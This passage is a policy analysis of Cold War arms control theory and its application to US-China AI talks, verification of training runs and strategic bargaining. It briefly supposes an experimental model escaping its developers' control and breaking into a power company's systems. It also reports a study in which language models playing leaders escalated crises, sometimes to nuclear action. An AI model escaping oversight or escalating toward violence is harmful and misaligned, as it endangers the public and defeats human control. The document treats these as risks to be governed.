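Jervis and Gavin both argue that the theory was wrong about the causes of war. Jervis could find hardly a single inadvertent war, meaning one that both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to undo. States fight over territory, dominance and ideology, and arms control can do little about any of these. Jervis saw much truth in the old Soviet complaint that American arms controllers focused on the military causes of war at the expense of the two countries' wider relations.

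Gavin applies this criticism to the cases that worried strategists in the 1950s. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor surprised American commanders, but both governments already understood that war was likely because the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia. Most historians now think that political decisions led to war in 1914, rather than railway timetables and mobilisation plans. Britain and France ran the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other. Even the Berlin crisis, in Gavin's account, ended with a political bargain over Germany, not a change in the nuclear balance.

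These cases show that unstable weapons seldom cause a war by themselves. They are weaker evidence on whether such weapons could turn a serious political crisis into a nuclear war, since no two nuclear powers with vulnerable forces and long-range missiles have ever fought one. Jervis similarly replied on the arms controllers' behalf that they had worried about how exposed weapons might affect rivals already close to war, and had never feared that Britain's exposed forces would tempt France to attack.

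Politics largely decided when arms control could succeed, but the theory helped to determine what the two governments agreed. Jervis observed in 1991 that agreements had come much faster once Mikhail Gorbachev began to liberalise the Soviet Union. START II, signed in 1993, combined deep cuts with a ban on land-based missiles carrying several warheads, the type that gave an attacker the greatest advantage. Better relations made the cuts possible, but they do not explain why negotiators singled out those missiles.

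### Allies and the stability–instability paradox

Secure nuclear forces on both sides might undermine extended deterrence by leaving the Soviet Union free to start a smaller war in Western Europe, where it and its allies had larger conventional forces. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this problem the stability–instability paradox. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Jervis quotes, concluded that the United States could not accept a degree of crisis stability that would keep it from using strategic nuclear weapons first.

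Jervis answered that this reasoning separates small wars from nuclear war too sharply, since nobody can be sure where the fighting will end once it starts. A Soviet government that expected to win a conventional war in Europe would still have to consider that the war might turn nuclear, however well both sides had protected their missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince Kennedy that the crisis had become too dangerous to continue.

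Jervis's reply also implies a limit on what arms control can do, because if it removed nearly all risk of escalation, leaders might provoke crises more freely or take bolder steps during them. Schelling and Halperin had conceded something similar, that local war might become more likely. Jervis added that his defence fails if a government believes it must be able to win at every level of fighting, because only one side can have that ability.

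Cameron's evidence raises a different difficulty, which is that allies also have to feel protected. West German leaders would be the first to suffer if deterrence failed, and they might seek their own bomb if they doubted the American promise to protect them. Washington told them that its weapons were better than Moscow's, and it kept building better ones partly so that this would remain true. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, saw that after making so much of this advantage, the government could hardly tell the allies that it no longer mattered. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter."

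On this view, the technological race that Schelling deplored helped hold the alliance together and discouraged more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Cameron concedes that the race's military value was doubtful. Jervis's answer does not fully solve the problem either, because the risk of escalation might deter the Soviet Union but still terrify West Germany. The United States wanted to maintain stability with the Soviet Union while reassuring its allies, and weapons that helped with one goal could undermine the other.

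### Schelling's advice on Berlin

In 1961, the year he published *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling also advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear risk against the Soviet Union. Moscow had threatened the Western position in West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany that NATO could not defend with conventional forces. Kennedy read Schelling's paper, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", over the weekend of 21 July, and Bundy noted that it had made a "deep impression" on the president.

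Schelling argued that a threat to begin with an all-out nuclear attack would not be believable. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a battle in Germany, since the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. Any nuclear strike, he thought, should instead make Soviet leaders back down by raising the risk of general war. He wanted the government to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which the message mattered more than the target. Gavin takes this to include a demonstration strike on Soviet territory, presumably after NATO had begun to lose a conventional battle.

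Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later called a nuclear demonstration strike a "mug's game." He warned that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and the United States twelve, until one side decided that a full first strike was better. The theory of surprise attack implies the same danger, because a demonstration strike would make Soviet leaders more afraid of a larger American attack.

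Jervis thought the two kinds of advice compatible in principle, since a state can make a believable threat to act if the enemy crosses a line, as deterrence requires, and a believable promise not to act if he doesn't, as arms control requires. But Schelling's case for limited strikes depended on both sides having secure forces, and Soviet forces were not yet secure in 1961, so he was recommending a risky policy before its safeguard was in place. Even with secure forces, the threat works only if some danger of losing control remains, and arms control aims to reduce that danger.

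Schelling's advice on coercion also influenced policy. Gavin traces the gradual bombing of North Vietnam partly to Schelling's ideas, through his friend John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence. The bombing was meant to change Hanoi's behaviour by inflicting pain in measured steps, and it failed. Schelling's attraction to both stability and nuclear threats was contradictory, but Gavin quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that it was common among the leading strategists of the period.

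### What Schelling thought had gone wrong

The 1972 agreements provoked a backlash from Americans who thought Moscow was using them to gain superiority. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, describes how the Reagan administration kept the language of stability but changed its meaning after taking office in 1981. Reagan's officials thought the danger came from aggressive Communist leaders rather than from the design of weapons, and that the United States needed superior forces to deter them. Gallagher argues that assumptions about stability changed for political reasons, and that no one had shown the older ones to be false.

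Schelling assessed arms control's record in "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985–86), which Krepon summarises in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk piece of the same title. Schelling called the ABM Treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". Since then, he complained, negotiators had turned from the character of weapons to their numbers, and each government was matching the other's forces whether or not it wanted such weapons. He noted that hardly anyone had given a convincing reason, apart from saving money, for preferring fewer weapons. He wanted both sides to have economical weapons that could survive a first strike but could not destroy the other side's missiles.

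Krepon agreed with Schelling about the weapons but defended reducing their numbers. He argued that falling totals show other countries that the nuclear powers are moving towards disarmament, which helps to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Cameron's research suggests another answer to Schelling's question. Arms control seemed to Schelling to have lost its purpose because he judged it by stability alone, while governments were also using it to manage their allies and voters and to control the spread of nuclear weapons.

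Schelling's "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" appeared in 1985, shortly before two major agreements. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of shorter-range missiles, and in 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But START II never took effect. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty so that it could build defences against smaller nuclear powers, and Russia then abandoned START II.

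The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START of 2010, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026) attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries that China's growing arsenal had made the force allowed by the treaty too small. The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a nationwide missile defence of the kind the ABM Treaty banned. Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt a model built for two superpowers to three.

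## Does the argument carry over to the United States, China and AI?

Schelling and Halperin had in mind two governments that would both lose a nuclear war. For their argument to carry over to AI, the United States and China must fear some loss in common, and neither can expect a lead that would win the competition for good. Each must also be able to observe the other's restraint without too great a burden, and to make its own companies comply. The condition that they fear a common loss holds fairly well. The most doubtful condition is that neither can expect a decisive lead, and much of the disagreement over current proposals is about whether it holds.

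### Who draws on the 1961 work

Near the end of *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, recalls Schelling and Halperin's description of arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. Most of his reasoning draws on later scholars of verification. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz cite Schelling but not Halperin, for the point that war is a non-zero-sum game. They define arms control for military AI more narrowly than Schelling and Halperin did, as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous systems. Their main example is a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A government that expects sabotage may have a reason to hurry or to attack first, and Schelling and Halperin wanted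 to remove such incentives.

Other writers reason in similar ways without clearly drawing on Schelling and Halperin. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, mention neither of them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. This resembles Schelling's argument, but game theory has been a standard tool for studying conflict for decades, so the resemblance does not establish his influence. Nor is his influence established by the fact that Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, and the Center for American Progress both hold, as he did, that rivals can cooperate without trust.

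### What Trump and Xi agreed

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting official talks on AI risk. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing the next month. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep models like Mythos away from nonstate actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

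After Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled its next session for November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

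The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The financial news site BigGo Finance went further in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), describing an agreement on basic safety rules, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" commits neither government to any particular act.

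In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) concludes that the September measures are not arms control. They restrain neither country's AI, leave the balance of power unchanged, and come with no verification or enforcement. The 1961 definition requires only military cooperation that makes war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for, not restraints, a change in the balance of power, verification or enforcement.

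By that definition, a working channel would count as arms control if the governments used it to explain incidents that either might mistake for an attack. Suppose an experimental American model escaped its developers' control and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might suspect an American operation. A quick, believable warning could help them, as Schelling hoped Soviet observers in the United States would help Moscow during a false alarm. Talks on keeping powerful models away from terrorists serve a common interest too, but they are arms control only if they also make war between the two countries less likely or less damaging. So far the governments have agreed to set up the channel, which is a step towards arms control in the 1961 sense.

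### From sharing information to limiting development

Lonergan prefers to call such steps confidence-building measures. They are voluntary and non-binding, and they make accidental escalation less likely by helping rivals communicate and see more of what the other is doing. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular talks modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that the two countries can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

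MacCarthy and Schonander want the American and Chinese governments to exchange technical knowledge about AI without bargaining over it. Experts would explain how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and how they keep models under control. Neither government would change its conduct in return for a change by the other. Their example is a 2024 declaration by President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say each government had already decided on this policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

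An exchange of this kind requires less than even a tacit agreement, and there is no bargain for either government to cheat on. However, it does not help a government that would like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. It may still make both countries safer, like the padlock in Schelling's comparison. An exchange can also go badly, as it did at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

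Some proposals would restrict AI development itself. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that limit Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

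### Advance warning of large training runs

Daley examines an agreement that would let both countries keep building advanced AI models but give each notice of what the other was doing. Developers create these models in training runs, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips. Each state would declare in advance any run that used more than a set amount of computation, and would let monitors follow it. Hiding a run above that threshold would violate the agreement.

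Each government would gain time to respond. If it cannot see its rival's progress, it may start an expensive emergency programme because of a rumour, or be unprepared for a real advance. Schelling had made a similar point about Soviet missile numbers. Daley thinks the bargain plausible if both governments expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency programme would cost more than secrecy is worth.

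National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical body under joint control would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and would ask for access if they did not match. To check that a training run had stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how heavily they were used and what the run involved.

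That information is also useful to an enemy. Monitors could learn how fast a state can assemble computing power, where it has bottlenecks, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its research. Daley takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but with that access it can also find weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war.

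The problem is worse when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which satellites can see and which have one obvious purpose, with biotechnology, where a single fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Computing clusters fall between the two. They are large, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

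Even with better technology, verification could expose secrets. A series of reports confirming only that a company had complied might reveal how often it ran experiments, and a record of broken chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing was. An enemy could store such data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. Daley describes a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and critics at home cite these doubts to demand more access. One remedy would be a system that discloses only whether a state has complied and lets that state check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such a system could withstand another state's intelligence services.

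Even a very good verification system would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on all nuclear tests would require inspectors to visit some of the doubtful sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Suppose there were 100 doubtful tremors a year. Three random visits would give a 3% chance of checking any given tremor, and seven would give 7%. Inspectors would raise both figures by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seismologists could not tell governments what chance was high enough.

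Each extra visit also gave the inspectors another chance to spy. The two governments still had other differences, and they never agreed on the full ban. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

A limit on computation would likewise require governments to decide how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Opponents could treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was worthless, as critics of the test ban did with muffled explosions, which were possible but difficult to carry out. The limit would also become less effective as training became more efficient, because runs below it could produce models it was meant to cover. Even without a new training run, a model can gain abilities by using more computation when it answers questions. Daley recommends that experts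 from both countries test monitoring methods together before negotiators harden their positions. Monitors would also have to work quickly, because a government needs to learn of a forbidden run before someone copies the finished model.

### Losses that both countries fear

Chinese and American officials describe several of the same dangers. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. In its account of the September summit, China said AI "must be kept under human control". Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by nonstate actors the most promising subject for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also suggests confidence-building measures for AI-enabled cyber incidents. Bessent said something similar after the May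 summit.

Some Chinese and American specialists have written proposals together. Brookings and Tsinghua have run an unofficial dialogue since October 2019, and members of both delegations, including Sisson, wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Their joint work is better evidence of common ground than an American's guess about what Beijing wants, although neither government has to follow the advice.

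Some experimental evidence also suggests that careless military use of AI would be dangerous to both countries. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old and the crises were artificial, but a later study of twelve newer models produced similar results.

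The two governments see some dangers differently. Lonergan notes that Beijing also judges AI by its effect on the security of the Communist Party, a concern that Washington does not share. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technological rise.

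### The prospect of a lasting lead

Secure retaliatory forces meant that neither superpower could expect to gain much by striking first, but AI may offer no equivalent. If the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system could keep its rival permanently behind, that country would have a strong reason to refuse both limits and warnings. Daley therefore describes the comparison with nuclear arms control as useful for method but not for strategy.

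Even a small chance of a permanent lead can make mutual warning a bad bargain for the leading country. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Daley, that mutual warning is worth 10 to the leader if the competition stays open. If its lead would otherwise have become permanent, warning lets the rival catch up and the leader loses 100. If p is the chance that the lead would have become permanent, the leader should agree only if 10(1 − p) is greater than 100p, which means that p must be below about 9%. The country in second place gains from warning either way.

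Martin and Kelly's claim that mutual restraint is rational depends on the same judgement. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government values joint restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Verification can give it that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 6, because it would bring lasting dominance, the government does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. Verification then helps only if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to resume the race before anyone has won.

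Some statements from Washington and Beijing suggest that leaders there value winning highly. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's goal to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. These statements don't show that either government expects its lead to be permanent, and both have still agreed to talk.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They also argue that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a deal that slows both countries.

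The best reply is that an agreement need not preserve the current ranking. Daley's proposed agreement would let China continue to catch up, and the weaker competitor would have the most to gain from warning. A country that is behind may even want limits, as the Soviet Union did on missile defences. An essay in Lawfare adds that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries could then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. But this makes agreement harder for Washington, which would have to accept that China might draw level.

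### Whether governments can bind their companies

The American and Soviet governments decided how many missiles to build, but private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz warn that competing firms may undervalue national interests. A promise by the American or Chinese government to limit or declare training runs would be worth little if that government could not control what happened in commercial data centres.

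The US government has shown it can act fast. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report these events, think the episode set back stable regulation. The order also governed access to finished models, whereas to enforce a limit on training, officials would have to know what companies were doing before they had anything to release.

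Beijing has great power over Chinese companies, but it might not use that power to enforce an agreement. It would have difficulty controlling models after their release. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open-source, so users can download and alter them without the developer's knowledge. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to abandon open-source release as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. The United States and China would also need help from other countries, because companies can rent chips abroad or split a training run among several places.

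### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all of these bargains. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They think China favours arms control because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They compare the likely result to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War. Like Gavin, they think the real problem is political conflict rather than the technology.

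They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would have nothing to count. (They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) Instead, they propose that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the advantage from these controls could last five to ten years.

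A former American arms control official, writing in CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shares some of this suspicion and thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments. The official still thinks Trump and Xi should discuss AI.

Schelling and Halperin never assumed that a rival would be honest, so the prospect of cheating counts most against agreements that a government cannot check. A channel for reporting accidents, or an exchange of safety techniques, would do the United States little harm even if China contributed nothing. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is strong against a treaty that regulates how people use a model, but weaker against Daley's proposal, which concerns large training runs and the chips and electricity they need.

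Officials who want to keep advanced chips out of China have to know where the chips are, and the same knowledge would help them judge whether China was declaring its training runs. But Dodge and Hochberg show that this knowledge is poor today, and monitors could not count chips that export officials had already lost track of. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.
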